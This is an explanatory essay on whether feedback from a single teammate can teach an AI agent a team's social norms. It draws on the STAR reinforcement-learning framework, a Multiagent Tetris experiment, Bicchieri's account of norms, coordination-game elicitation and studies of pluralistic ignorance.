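# Can one teammate's feedback teach an AI the norms of a whole team?

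## What is assumed when one teammate teaches an AI agent the team's norms?

A social norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group follow because they believe that enough others follow it and think it should be followed. Waiting in line at a coffee counter is a norm, but putting milk in the coffee is only a widespread preference, since nobody demands it of anyone else. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) draws this contrast and defines a norm as an instruction to do or not do something that, in a given community and context, a sufficient number of members demand of each other and a sufficient number in fact follow. On this definition, a norm depends on what many people demand and do, so one person can report it accurately or inaccurately but cannot decide what it is.

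A personal judgement is what one person thinks is acceptable, whatever the group thinks, while a perceived norm is what that person believes the group considers acceptable. Someone in a shared office may see no harm in taking calls at her desk but believe, wrongly, that her colleagues mind.

Researchers want AI agents, meaning robots or programs that choose their own actions, to follow the norms of the people they work with. Many of these norms are unwritten and differ between workplaces, which makes them hard to program in advance, so some researchers have people teach them to the agents instead. This is part of value learning, in which an AI infers what people value from their behaviour or feedback rather than being given fixed rules. *Teaching is a Process* (2026), a study of how people teach robots, distinguishes evaluative feedback (praise or blame for what the robot did), corrective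 advice (a specific change to what it did) and demonstration (showing it what to do). A rater is anyone whose judgement of an action or an AI output is used to train or test an AI, so a teammate who gives a robot feedback is a rater.

Collecting feedback from every member of a team takes time, so a convenient shortcut is to treat one person's feedback as the view of the team. Alkoby, Rath and Stone took this shortcut in *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* and stated the assumptions behind it. They called their framework STAR, for "Socially Training Agents via Reinforcement".

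### TAMER: learning from a trainer's approval

STAR extends an older method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent receives reward from its environment, such as points in a game, and must work out which of its many earlier actions earned it. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, replaced that reward with feedback from a person, who watches the agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent treats each press as a label on what it has just done. From these labels it fits a model of the trainer's reinforcement function, H: S × A → ℝ, which assigns a number to every action in every state of the task. It then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. It does not plan ahead, because the trainer can consider an action's long-term effects before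 pressing a key.

Nine people, some of whom did not know how to program, trained Tetris agents this way. By the third game, the agents cleared 65.89 lines on average. None of the self-taught programs that Knox and Stone list for comparison had cleared more than 5 by then, although some cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. *Deep TAMER* (2017) added a deep neural network, and people used it to train agents in 15 minutes to play an Atari bowling game. Most of those agents outscored their trainers, so a person can teach a task by judging how an agent does it, without being especially good at it themselves.

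Knox and Stone state that the trainer alone defines the best policy in TAMER, since the agent seeks only the trainer's approval. This did little harm in their experiments, which included Tetris, because they told trainers to aim for the highest game score and could use that score afterwards to judge the teaching. A team's norms have no such score, so if the trainer misjudges what colleagues accept, nothing in the agent's data will reveal it.

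When the trainer gives no feedback, a TAMER agent leaves its model unchanged, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or left. This is sensible with one trainer, but in a team it means that the model learns only from colleagues who give feedback and misses the objections of those who keep quiet.

### How STAR works

Alkoby and colleagues set their work in ad hoc teamwork, the study of AI agents that join a team formed for a particular purpose and so cannot agree on strategies beforehand. They start by distinguishing effectiveness from acceptability. An action can achieve its goal and still be unacceptable, such as stealing to get a million dollars, or a robot pushing to the front of a queue to finish its errand sooner. TAMER gives the trainer one signal to cover both effectiveness and acceptability, while STAR gives the trainer a separate signal for each.

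The framework assumes that the person has two mental functions for judging actions. The effectiveness function, H_e: S × A → ℝ, scores how useful an action is in a given state. The social function, H_s: S × A → {0, 1}, gives 1 if the action is permissible in that state and 0 if it is unacceptable.

1. The agent acts, and the person responds on two separate channels, one for effectiveness and one for permissibility.
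2. The agent fits a model of each function from these responses.
3. At the next decision, an action selector proposes the action with the highest predicted effectiveness.
4. A social filter checks the proposal against the model of H_s. If the model gives 1, the agent carries out the action.
5. If the model gives 0, the selector proposes the next most effective action, and so on until one passes.
6. The action that passes goes back to the learning component, together with the state, as an example of the most effective action among the permissible ones.

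The agent picks the action a that maximises its estimate of H_e(s, a) among those for which its estimate of H_s(s, a) equals 1. It rejects any action that fails this filter, however useful the action is, but it can still choose one that a colleague mildly dislikes if the estimate of H_s is 1. It therefore matters a great deal what H_s contains and whose H_s the agent has learned.

### What has to be true

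Alkoby and colleagues set out the conditions under which they expect the framework to work.

- Norms are specific to each team of people. The agent is not looking for a universal standard.
- Within a team, members hold a consistent view of the norms.
- Every action in every state is either permissible or unacceptable, with a clear boundary between the two.
- In every state at least one permissible action exists.
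- The agent's only purpose in this respect is to learn the team's social function. It does not judge what the team has chosen to permit.

They also leave out actions that could cause real harm, which they think the law should forbid outright. Alkoby and colleagues presented a shorter version at the 2019 AAMAS conference on autonomous agents. It describes the framework but omits the list of assumptions and the experiment.

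The consistency condition lets a single teammate do the teaching. Suppose a team has five members, each with a social function. If the five functions are identical, it makes no difference who holds the button, and "the team's social function" is simply the one they share. If two members differ over even one kind of action, the team has no single social function. The agent still learns just as smoothly, but it learns the social function of the person who gave the feedback. That person's own opinion can also differ from what he or she believes the team accepts, and one button cannot show which of the two led to a press.

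The other conditions depend on this one. It is fairly safe to assume that some permissible action always exists when the team shares a single function, but when there are several functions, each member may find something acceptable while no action is acceptable to all of them. The two-valued scale also records both a slight reservation and real outrage as 0, so two people who nearly agree can seem to flatly contradict each other. Alkoby and colleagues admit that the scale is too crude for morality, where killing is worse than stealing a dollar, and they name it as the assumption to relax next, but they do not say the same about consistency.

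They defend this assumption by limiting STAR to cases in which people clearly understand what is acceptable, which they regard as more common. Their example is the driving norms of a particular city, where they expect broad agreement. They grant that people sometimes find it hard to specify a norm at all, and mention the trolley problem, the puzzle of whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several.

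City driving is a good example for Alkoby and colleagues. A city's drivers deal with one another all day and honk at breaches, and a newcomer could probably learn a good deal from almost any local passenger. It is less clear that a small working team resembles a city's drivers. If the human members of an ad hoc team met that morning, any agreement among them has to come from the society around them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that each team has its own norms. Alkoby and colleagues illustrate the kind of team they have in mind with a construction crew whose members want different sorts of house and would each rather not do more than their share of the work. Such a crew could easily disagree about what counts as a fair share. Alkoby and colleagues don't measure how often teams agree, so a user can learn from their defence what kind of team STAR should work in, but not how to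 recognise one.

Alkoby and colleagues criticise earlier work for ignoring that norms change over time and are not universally agreed upon. STAR allows for variation between teams, since each can teach its own code, but it assumes there is none within a team.

### The Tetris experiment

To test the framework, Alkoby and colleagues built Multiagent Tetris, in which agents share one board and take turns controlling a set number of falling blocks. They all aim to clear as many rows as possible, and each agent's score depends on the rows the whole team clears. The blocks are coloured, and each agent has likes and dislikes about which colours are next to each other. An agent's affinity for a board is the number of adjacent pairs it likes minus the number it dislikes, with strong likes and dislikes counting double.

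A social code sets how far an agent must respect these preferences. The experiment used two codes. Under the global code, a move is unacceptable only if it lowers the sum of all the agents' affinities, so one agent may lose as long as the team as a whole does not. Under the simple code, a move is unacceptable if it harms any other agent at all. Alkoby and colleagues consider both codes common in real societies.

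The team in every run consisted of two agents and one human who gave feedback. The experimenters justified using only one human with the consistency assumption, reasoning that if all teammates share the same norms, a second would add nothing. They told this person the rules of the game and which of the two codes to apply. To keep the feedback consistent, they then replaced the person with a programmed proxy that followed a fixed policy a human had taught it. Every design was tested on the same ten games, with the blocks arriving in the same order.

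The four designs differed in how much of the feedback reached the agents. Because obeying a code can only reduce the number of rows a team clears, Alkoby and colleagues also calculated the most rows a team could clear using only permissible moves.

| Design | What the agents received | Permissible moves | Rows cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness-alone | Feedback on effectiveness only | Low share | Most |
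| Social-alone | Feedback on permissibility only | Highest share | Fewest |
| Blended | Both kinds, merged into one signal | Low share, mostly similar to effectiveness-alone | Fairly close to effectiveness-alone |
| Parallel (full STAR) | Both kinds, on separate channels | Improving as the agents learned | Very close to the permissible ceiling in the last three games |

The pattern held under both codes. The blended result is the most informative because these agents received social feedback and still behaved almost as if they had not. Merged signals are hard to interpret because a move that is effective but unacceptable meets the stated conditions for both praise and blame. Separate channels remove the ambiguity, and the agents in the parallel design learned both functions. Under the simple code, the designs that ignored or blended the social signal cleared so many more rows than the others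 that their curves would not fit on the same graph, which gives an idea of how many rows a team forgoes by following that code.

This is reasonable small-scale evidence, from one proxy and two agents, that two channels work better than one. It doesn't test whether one person can represent a team. The experimenters supplied the code, so the proxy never had to work out what teammates thought, and there were no other human teammates to disagree. The experimenters also scored the agents against the same code the proxy was teaching, so the scores measure how faithfully the code passed from teacher to agent, and the curves would have been equally good if the teacher's code had been eccentric.

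### One move under two codes

In the experiment, the first agent likes red next to green (+1), strongly likes green next to blue (+2) and dislikes red next to blue (−1). The second agent likes green next to blue (+1), strongly likes red next to blue (+2) and strongly dislikes red next to green (−2). Both are indifferent to pairs of the same colour.

If agent 2 places a block that creates one red-blue pair and changes nothing else, agent 1 loses 1 and agent 2 gains 2, so the team's total rises by 1. The global code permits this move, but the simple code forbids it because agent 1 is worse off.

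Suppose the team had two human members, Ana, who held the global code, and Ben, who held the simple one. Ana would mark the move permissible and Ben would mark it unacceptable, even though both understood the game and judged carefully. The table covers every move that creates a single new pair of different colours without clearing a row.

| New pair | Placed by | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Team total | Ana (global code) | Ben (simple code) |
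|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-blue | Agent 1 | −1 | +2 | +1 | Permissible | Permissible |
| Red-blue | Agent 2 | −1 | +2 | +1 | Permissible | Unacceptable |
| Red-green | Agent 1 | +1 | −2 | −1 | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Red-green | Agent 2 | +1 | −2 | −1 | Unacceptable | Permissible |
| Green-blue | Either | +2 | +1 | +3 | Permissible | Permissible |

When agent 2 creates a red-green pair, it harms only itself and slightly helps agent 1. Ana objects because the team loses more than it gains, but Ben does not object. Ben's code is therefore not just a stricter version of Ana's, and an agent could not safely learn from whichever teammate seems harder to please.

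Ana and Ben agree on most of these moves, and someone who watched them for a few minutes could easily conclude that they shared a code. If Ana does the teaching, the agent will learn to let agent 2's red-blue pairs through the filter, and Ben will regard this as a breach every time. The agent will have no record of an error, since Ana never complained. If both of them give feedback, the agent receives a 1 and a 0 for the same action in the same state. Alkoby and colleagues allow more than one human teammate to give feedback, but they provide no rule for such a conflict, because it cannot occur under their assumptions.

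They could reply that the team does have a code and that either Ana or Ben has misread it. If so, the conflict is an error that more feedback or a conversation should correct. But the team may never have settled the matter, in which case more feedback would only record the disagreement more precisely. We can't tell these two cases apart from the button presses, which look the same in both.

### Norm teaching after STAR

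Malle and colleagues at Brown University proposed in 2020 that designers first survey a community to learn its norms, load the results into the robot as a starting set, and only then let people correct it. The teachers would be a sample of the community where the robot will work. Because the teaching happens offline, the robot could compare feedback from all of them, point out inconsistencies and ask for clarification. They had not yet tested the whole proposal.

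Two studies tested the survey stage. In one, 80 online participants looked at photographs of places such as a library or a restaurant and typed what one is supposed to do there (prescriptions) or not allowed to do (prohibitions). On average, 77 per cent wrote down the most common prescription for a scene, but agreement fell quickly for less common ones. In the other, 100 people judged a supplied set of candidate norms, and more than nine in ten recognised the prescriptions that belonged to a scene. Participants agreed less about prohibitions in both studies. This is a slight problem for STAR, because its social channel is meant to signal which actions are unacceptable. But the participants were strangers looking at photographs, and members of a real team might agree more.

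Two years later, *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, by Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues from the same laboratory, combined two things that human teachers do: telling a learner the right action and scoring the action it took. The robot had to cross a simulated grid of 50 cells to reach a goal while avoiding prohibited cells. The teachers were programs, each following one strategy, and a mixture of about 70 per cent instruction and 30 per cent evaluation gave the best compromise between reaching the goal and avoiding violations. A companion paper, *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), reports that people teaching norms to a simulated robot do mix the two methods. It calls the target of learning "the teacher's intended norms", which accurately describes what such a method can recover.

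In their closing paragraph, Hsiung and colleagues call it a fundamental challenge that norms generally require community agreement while "people often disagree". They write that a robot learner must be able to respond to such disagreement, perhaps by asking the people themselves to clarify or resolve it, but they leave this for future work.

Some researchers have AI systems learn from several sources. *MORAL*, a method for settings in which norms conflict, combines diverse demonstrations of social norms into one policy that people can then tune. *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025) deals with teachers who give conflicting advice, but it treats the conflict as a question of whom to trust, and its teachers differ over task rewards such as speed and reliability. That approach suits cases where some teachers are better than others, but it fits Ana and Ben poorly because neither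 is less trustworthy than the other.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a single source of norms, but it has no human teacher. A newcomer agent enters a simulated community with a hidden rule, such as which door to leave by, and has to infer the rule from the public penalties that follow each breach. The penalties come automatically from one fixed rule that applies to everyone and marks every move as permissible or not, the same two-valued form as H_s. Even with this perfect agreement, the task is hard for current systems. The strongest model tested, Claude Opus 5, completed its task without a violation in 55.3 per cent of test episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 44.0 per cent, and 90.7 per cent once it was told the rule. The models learned mainly from their own penalties, less from penalties to others, and hardly at all from watching others comply. They therefore do not yet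 learn well from the conduct of a whole group, which might have made an agent less dependent on one teacher. *NormGym* lists multiple and changing norms among the features of real settings that its test leaves out.

*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) describes SocialBot, a dialogue agent that is the closest recent parallel to STAR's use of a human teacher. A user tells SocialBot in ordinary sentences what it may reveal about her and to whom, and can add exceptions or change her mind later. SocialBot keeps each user's statements separate and consults only the person whose information is at stake. It gave the right answer in all 1,536 synthetic dialogues that Olson and colleagues wrote to cover the possible kinds of conflict between one user's statements. They acknowledge that SocialBot cannot weigh the normative beliefs of several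 people.

That limitation may not matter much for privacy. A person has a special claim to decide who hears about her own medical records, so it is right for her alone to teach the agent when to share them. But no one person has that kind of claim over the rules of a shared board, a building site or a hospital ward.

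## Does a person's feedback report the team's norm or a personal opinion?

A nurse who has worked on a hospital ward for years may know its rules well enough to teach them to a robot, even though no nurse decides them alone. Whether her feedback teaches those rules depends on what she means when she presses the "unacceptable" button. Suppose a delivery robot reads patients' names aloud as it brings supplies to their beds, and three nurses object.

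| What the press expresses | Why the nurse presses | On learning that colleagues accept the announcements |
|---|---|---|
| A preference | The robot's voice irritates her | She would still dislike it |
| A moral view | He thinks nobody should speak patients' names in a corridor | He would still object, and think his colleagues mistaken |
| A perceived norm | She has no objection herself but believes the ward does | She would stop pressing |

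A moral view is a personal judgement about what is acceptable. A preference doesn't involve that judgement, since people can dislike something and still grant that it is allowed. Only the nurse with the perceived norm is trying to tell the robot about the team, but STAR would store a 0 for all three. Real motives are also harder to separate than those in the table, because a nurse who finds the voice irritating may easily persuade herself that everyone else does too.

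### What people do and what they think one should do

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri uses a question like the one in the last column to distinguish social norms from other rules. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), she imagines a man who tells the truth out of habit and asks whether he would continue if he found that people systematically lie. If he would not, his preference for honesty depends on what he expects of others. Bicchieri argues that people's preference for following a social norm always depends on such expectations.

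She distinguishes empirical expectations, which are beliefs that enough people in the group follow the rule, from normative expectations, which are beliefs that enough people in the group think the rule ought to be followed. A rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know that it applies and would prefer to follow it provided they hold both expectations. Some people also need to believe that others might punish a breach. Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, call the empirical expectation a first-order belief, about what people will do, and the normative expectation a second-order belief, about what people believe should be done.

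This definition does not include a person's own opinion of the rule. Bicchieri says she would not try to ask for a salary in line with her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. She might think seniority is a poor basis for pay and still be able to report the norm accurately.

The person best able to report a team's norm is therefore someone with an accurate normative expectation, who knows what colleagues think one should do. An accurate empirical expectation, or knowing what colleagues actually do, also helps, because a rule that everyone endorses but nobody follows is hardly a norm. But it isn't enough, because a common habit, like putting milk in coffee, need not be a norm. Observation is even less informative about prohibitions. Bicchieri points out that when a norm forbids something, we usually see only that nobody does it, and we can't tell why without finding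 out what people believe. The "unacceptable" button is meant to teach prohibitions, so a teacher who has only watched her colleagues may have little to pass on.

Bicchieri's account also partly supports learning a team's norms from one teammate. She expects that in a small group nearly every member will be ready to follow the group's norms if the others do, so almost any member should know the rules. But she adds that people form different beliefs about how many others comply, and differ in how many must comply before they will too, so two nurses can know the same rule and disagree about whether it is still in force.

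Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *Feature-based Joint Planning and Norm Learning in Collaborative Games*, show in mathematical form why an observer finds it hard to separate a person's own wishes from a norm. They give each agent i a total reward for being in state s:

R_i(s) = R_individual,i(s) + R_norm(s)

All agents share the norm part of the reward, but the individual part can differ between them. If a robot learns only that a teammate's total reward for some state is −1, it can't tell how much of that comes from her own wishes. Ho and colleagues avoid the problem by studying games in which all players want the same thing. In one, pairs of people had to swap ends of a small grid without colliding, and both earned a bonus if they reached their goals together. The players changed the row on which they passed each other in only 14 per cent of rounds, much as the model predicted for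 people who had settled on a norm. Bicchieri would call this a convention, because neither player gives anything up by keeping to it. She reserves "social norm" for situations where interests partly conflict, and there the robot would have to estimate both parts of the reward at once.

### Paying people to report the norm

Economists have a way to get people to report the norm instead of their own opinion. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), Krupka and Weber described a situation to a group of people and asked them to rate each available action on a four-point scale, from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They paid a bonus to anyone whose rating of one randomly chosen action matched the most common rating in the session. Participants with an unusual opinion would probably miss the bonus if they reported it, so they had a reason to predict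 what everyone else would answer. Krupka and Weber reason that participants who can't talk to each other will base their answers on the norm they all recognise. The scale had no neutral option because participants might have converged on it just because it was in the middle.

The 199 participants, recruited through three American universities, received $7 for coming and could win another $5 or $10. They read about a person who decides how to divide $10 with a stranger. In one version, the decider starts with all the money and can give some away. In the other, each starts with $5, and the decider can give money to the stranger or take it from them. Both versions allow the same final divisions. Krupka and Weber scored the ratings from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate).

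| Final split (decider, stranger) | Decider starts with $10: mean and most common rating | Each starts with $5: mean and most common rating |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80, very inappropriate (82%) | −0.90, very inappropriate (91%) |
| $8, $2 | −0.44, somewhat inappropriate (51%) | −0.67, very inappropriate (55%) |
| $6, $4 | 0.14, somewhat appropriate (61%) | −0.09, somewhat inappropriate (46%) |
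| $5, $5 | 0.87, very appropriate (83%) | 0.93, very appropriate (89%) |
| $0, $10 | 0.18, very appropriate (43%) | 0.04, very appropriate (38%) |

People judged it worse to take $3 from a stranger than to give him only $2, although he ends up with $2 either way. They could easily anticipate one another's ratings of an equal split, but when the decider gave away all $10, 43 per cent answered "very appropriate" and 26 per cent "very inappropriate". They stood to earn money by matching the common answer, so the most likely explanation is that no clear norm covers such generosity. A single teacher would still have given one answer or the other, and that feedback would not have revealed the disagreement.

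To check that the ratings measured something real, Krupka and Weber used them to predict what other people would do with actual money. Because raters judged taking to be worse than failing to give, the researchers expected more equal splits when both people started with $5. Leaving aside the few deciders who gave away more than half, 37 per cent split the money equally in that version, against 17 per cent in the other. The researchers also predicted that people who took something would more often take everything, since they had already behaved badly, and they did (52 per cent against 40). From these choices, the researchers estimated that people would give up about $5.66 to do something very appropriate rather than very inappropriate.

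The method needs more than one teammate, because the bonus depends on what others answer, but a few respondents are enough and they don't have to be neutral. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) gave the task separately to deciders, recipients and people with no stake, and the norms they elicited were stable across these roles.

Other researchers assume that people report the norm without being paid to. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used 555 Americans' ratings of how appropriate it is to do things like laugh at a job interview or read in church. They treat each rating as the person's estimate of a shared standard more than a preference. They therefore measured how far each person's ratings were from the average and compared this with the errors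 of language models predicting the average. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average than all 555 people, and three later models came closer than at least 96 per cent of them.

If the premise holds, a language model can judge broad American norms more accurately than almost any one American. But Strimling and colleagues told the models to predict the average rating, while they asked people only for their own ratings. Someone who knew that most people frown on cursing in a bar, but saw nothing wrong with it herself, would count as inaccurate if she gave her own opinion. The comparison therefore can't separate people who misjudged the norm from people who disagreed with it. A bonus for matching the average would have helped separate them. The models also made some strange errors. For example, GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.02 out of 9, while people rated it 7.72. Knowing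 broad American norms also wouldn't help a robot much with rules that only one ward has.

### How people misjudge their own group

Even a teammate who sincerely tries to report the norm can get it wrong. One such error is the false consensus effect, in which people tend to think their own choices and opinions are more common than people who differ from them think they are. In the classic study by Ross, Greene and House (1977), students who agreed to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board guessed that most others would agree too, and those who refused guessed that most would refuse. Another is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold one opinion but wrongly believe that most of the others hold the opposite one.

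In the best-known study of pluralistic ignorance, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller (1993) asked students from all four college years how comfortable they and the average student were with drinking on campus. On average, students rated themselves as less comfortable than the average student, which can't be true of a whole student body. They also rated themselves as less comfortable than their own friends. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, add that students overestimated how uniform their peers' opinions were. So a student teaching a robot the campus norm would probably have overstated how lenient it was and been too sure of it.

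They also cite a survey by Perkins and Berkowitz (1986) that gives an idea of the size of the error. Almost two thirds of the students said they thought getting drunk occasionally was fine as long as it didn't interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20 per cent chose either of two more permissive statements for themselves, but over 60 per cent chose one of those two as the general attitude on campus.

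Students may have played down their own comfort with drinking to look responsible. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, took more care to avoid this problem. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of 30 drawn from the same part of the city. Each man said anonymously on a smartphone whether he agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many of the other 29 agreed. The closest guess won a $20 gift card. 87 per cent of the men agreed, and about three quarters guessed too low.

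The average participant knew 15 of the others in the room, so knowing one another had not corrected the mistake. In a national online survey of about 1,500 men, 82 per cent agreed with the statement about women's work, and 92 per cent underestimated how many others did. To check that the men weren't just giving a respectable answer, Bursztyn and colleagues gave half of this sample a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with. Only some of the lists included the statement about women's work, and the difference between the average counts put agreement with it at 80 per cent without revealing any individual's answer. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of male and female students in Riyadh, largely replicates the underestimation but finds markedly different patterns for questions about how women's work affects the family.

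The Saudi data also show some sign of false consensus. Men who opposed women working outside the home underestimated support by significantly more than men who favoured it. Pluralistic ignorance, where people think that others differ from them, can occur alongside false consensus, where people think that others are like them. Suppose 87 in 100 people approve of something, those who approve guess that 65 do, and those who disapprove guess 50. Both groups guess too low, and each group's guess still leans towards its own opinion. A teacher's report of what her team accepts can therefore be wrong both because the whole team shares a mistake and because her own opinion skews her estimate.

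Bursztyn and colleagues then told half of the men in the Riyadh sessions how the others had really answered. Every man could choose between a small gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who were not told, 23 per cent chose the service, and the information raised this by 9 percentage points. Three to five months later, wives of the informed men were more likely to have applied for a job outside the home (by 10 points, from 6 per cent) and to have had an interview for one (by 5 points, from 1 per cent). The study was too small to establish an effect on employment.

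These results raise the question of whether a good witness should be accurate about the norm or about what her colleagues actually think. On Bicchieri's definition, a norm rests on what people believe about each other, and those beliefs can be false. She gives the example of women who dislike wearing a veil but all wear one because each believes the others think she ought to. If the nurses on our ward don't mind hearing patients' names but each believes that the rest do, a nurse who presses "unacceptable" reports the ward's norm correctly but is wrong about what her colleagues think. A robot that learns from her will fit in, but it will also stop saying the names, which was the one thing that might have led the nurses to discuss the norm.

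In another Saudi survey, men who often discussed with friends and relatives whether women should be allowed to work had very small misperceptions, while those who rarely discussed it had very large ones. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that one teammate is least qualified to teach the norms the team doesn't talk about.

### Rank, newcomers and reluctant enforcers

People's views of their workplace's norms can depend on their role. Burks and Krupka (2012) used the matching task in a real firm to study how financial advisers should behave towards clients. Krupka and Weber report that the norms differed between the advisers and their supervisors, and that people tended to be less satisfied with their jobs where perceptions of the norms didn't match. A respondent's role made no difference in the money-sharing game, but an experimenter assigns those roles for an hour or so, while a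 supervisor may have spent years hearing complaints that never reach the advisers. Supervisors can also punish people, so a junior colleague who is asked what her team accepts may reasonably answer with what her supervisor will tolerate.

Newcomers lack the observations that expectations are built on, and in an ad hoc team everyone is a newcomer. Bicchieri says that empirical expectations come from seeing people behave in a certain way over a long time, and notes how slowly foreigners learn prohibitions that nobody spells out. A newcomer can only go by what colleagues do in public, which is how pluralistic ignorance gets passed on. This also makes newcomers' misjudgements fairly easy to correct. Schroeder and Prentice worked with 452 first-year students soon after they arrived at Princeton. Some groups discussed the evidence that students misjudge one another's attitudes to drinking, and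 others discussed how to make responsible decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, students in the first set of groups reported drinking significantly less than those in the second, apparently because they felt less bound by the drinking norm. These were self-reports from a subsample, but the researchers had assigned the groups at random.

Some members will enforce a rule they privately reject. A nurse who sees no harm in the robot's announcements may still press the button because a colleague is standing next to her and she doesn't want to seem careless about privacy. Her colleague then takes the press as further evidence that the ward objects. Bursztyn and colleagues kept answers anonymous, even turning every other chair to face the back of the room, but people who train a robot while they work with it may not have that anonymity. Private opinions may also change. In one of Prentice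 and Miller's studies, male students' attitudes to drinking shifted over a semester towards the position they wrongly attributed to the average student.

### Asking about the team instead of the self

Organisational researchers address part of this problem by how they word their questions. In 1998 David Chan described several ways to build a measure of a team from its members' answers. In his direct consensus model, members answer about themselves ("What do you think?"), while in his referent-shift model they answer about the team ("What does this team expect?"), so everyone is describing the same thing. The answers still come from individuals, and researchers still have to check that members agree before treating the result as a fact about the team.

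Applying this to STAR would take almost no work. The button could read "my team would not accept this" instead of "unacceptable", and the instructions could tell people to leave out their own opinions. The nurse who merely dislikes the voice would know not to press it, and the nurse with the moral view would have to ask himself whether the others share it. Disagreement would also be more informative. Two people can give different personal judgements and both answer correctly, but if they disagree about what the team expects, either one is mistaken or the team has no settled norm.

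The question needs careful wording, though, because "expect" can mean "predict" or "demand". Asking what the team expects may therefore elicit an empirical expectation when the robot needs a normative one. "The team" can also mean the people on this shift, the whole ward or the person in charge of it. In *When in Rome*, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) studied norms of tipping and punctuality, which vary between countries. They told respondents to match the ratings of either another participant from the same university or one defined by place of birth. A robot could likewise ask what the night staff think one should do.

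Better wording cannot give people knowledge they don't have, so a newcomer will still guess. A nurse who wants to please her supervisor can still slant her answer. Pluralistic ignorance is the hardest case, because the whole team makes the same error. Members would give the same wrong account of their colleagues' opinions whether they were asked what the ward expects or paid to match the most common answer, and their agreement would look like strong evidence. The mistake shows up only if each member also says privately what they think, so that someone can compare the opinions with the beliefs about them. Bursztyn and colleagues found it this way. A single teammate can't supply that comparison, however carefully the robot words its question.

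## How much do people's moral and social judgements differ, and how much of it is error?

If a second nurse took over teaching the robot, some of the feedback would change. Part of the change would reflect lasting differences between the two nurses, and part would be chance, because even the first nurse would not have given exactly the same answers twice. A robot with one teacher can't separate lasting differences from chance, but researchers who collect ratings from many people can.

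### The parts of a rating

Suppose that rater r judges scenario s on occasion t, using a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Statisticians write the rating as a sum:

Y_rst = μ + S_s + R_r + RS_rs + E_rst

- μ is the average of all the ratings.
- S_s, the scenario effect, is how far people in general rate this scenario above or below that average.
- R_r, the rater effect, is how much more lenient or strict this rater is than the others.
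- RS_rs, the rater-by-scenario effect, is this rater's particular view of this scenario, after allowing for the other two effects.
- E_rst is occasion noise, which covers whatever would differ if the same rater judged the same scenario again, such as tiredness or a slip of the finger.

If these effects are independent, the variance of the ratings is the sum of their variances. The variance of the scenario effect is the shared variance, which comes from differences between scenarios that raters agree on. The variances of the rater effect and the rater-by-scenario effect add up to the idiosyncratic variance, which comes from stable differences between people.

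Take two nurses who rate two things that a delivery robot does.

| | Reads names aloud | Overtakes patients in the corridor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nurse | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Second nurse | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Average | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The first nurse is 2 points stricter than average, and overtaking scores 1 point below average, so we would expect her to give it 6 − 2 − 1 = 3. She gave it 2. The 1-point difference could reflect a lasting dislike of robots that overtake, or a robot may have startled her that morning. We could find out only by asking her again. If she rates the same scenario twice, every term except the noise stays the same, so any difference between her two answers is noise. Across many raters and scenarios, the variance of these differences is twice the variance of the occasion noise. If each rater rates each scenario only once, researchers can estimate only the sum of the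 noise and the rater-by-scenario effect.

Repeated judgements of beauty can help separate differences in taste from error. Researchers had people rate faces, abstract three-dimensional objects or grids of random colours, rating each one twice. With faces, people agreed fairly well with their own earlier ratings (an average correlation of 0.62) and to some extent with one another (0.34). With the objects, they still agreed with themselves (0.49) but not at all with one another. With the colour grids, they hardly agreed even with themselves (0.07). People who disagree about an object therefore probably have different tastes, but disagreements about the grids come mostly from ratings that people wouldn't repeat. A single round of ratings would have shown the same lack of agreement in both cases.

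### Everyday norms and the moral circle

People differ a good deal about everyday behaviour, even within one country. Strimling and colleagues compared language models with 555 Americans, who between them rated 555 scenarios. Each scenario paired one of 37 behaviours, such as whistling or taking a selfie, with one of 15 situations, such as a bus or a family dinner. Each participant rated 50 scenarios, and each scenario received about 40 ratings.

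The standard error of a scenario's average rating was typically 0.32 points. Multiplying by the square root of 40 gives a standard deviation of about 2 points on the scale of 0 to 9, so two Americans judging the same act would often differ by a couple of points. By the same conversion, the standard deviation ranged from about 0.3 points for the scenario with the most agreement to more than 3 for the one with the least. The highest possible value is about 4.5, when half of the people answer 0 and the other half 9. Almost any participant's rating would therefore have represented the group's view of the scenario with the most agreement, but no single rating could have done so for the one with the least.

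GPT-4.5's predictions missed the average rating by a mean of 0.68 points, closer than any participant came. The rating model helps to explain why. A person's rating includes a rater effect, a rater-by-scenario effect and occasion noise, while GPT-4.5 was only predicting the average. Strimling and colleagues also averaged five GPT-4.5 predictions for each scenario, which removed some of the noise in them, while each person answered once.

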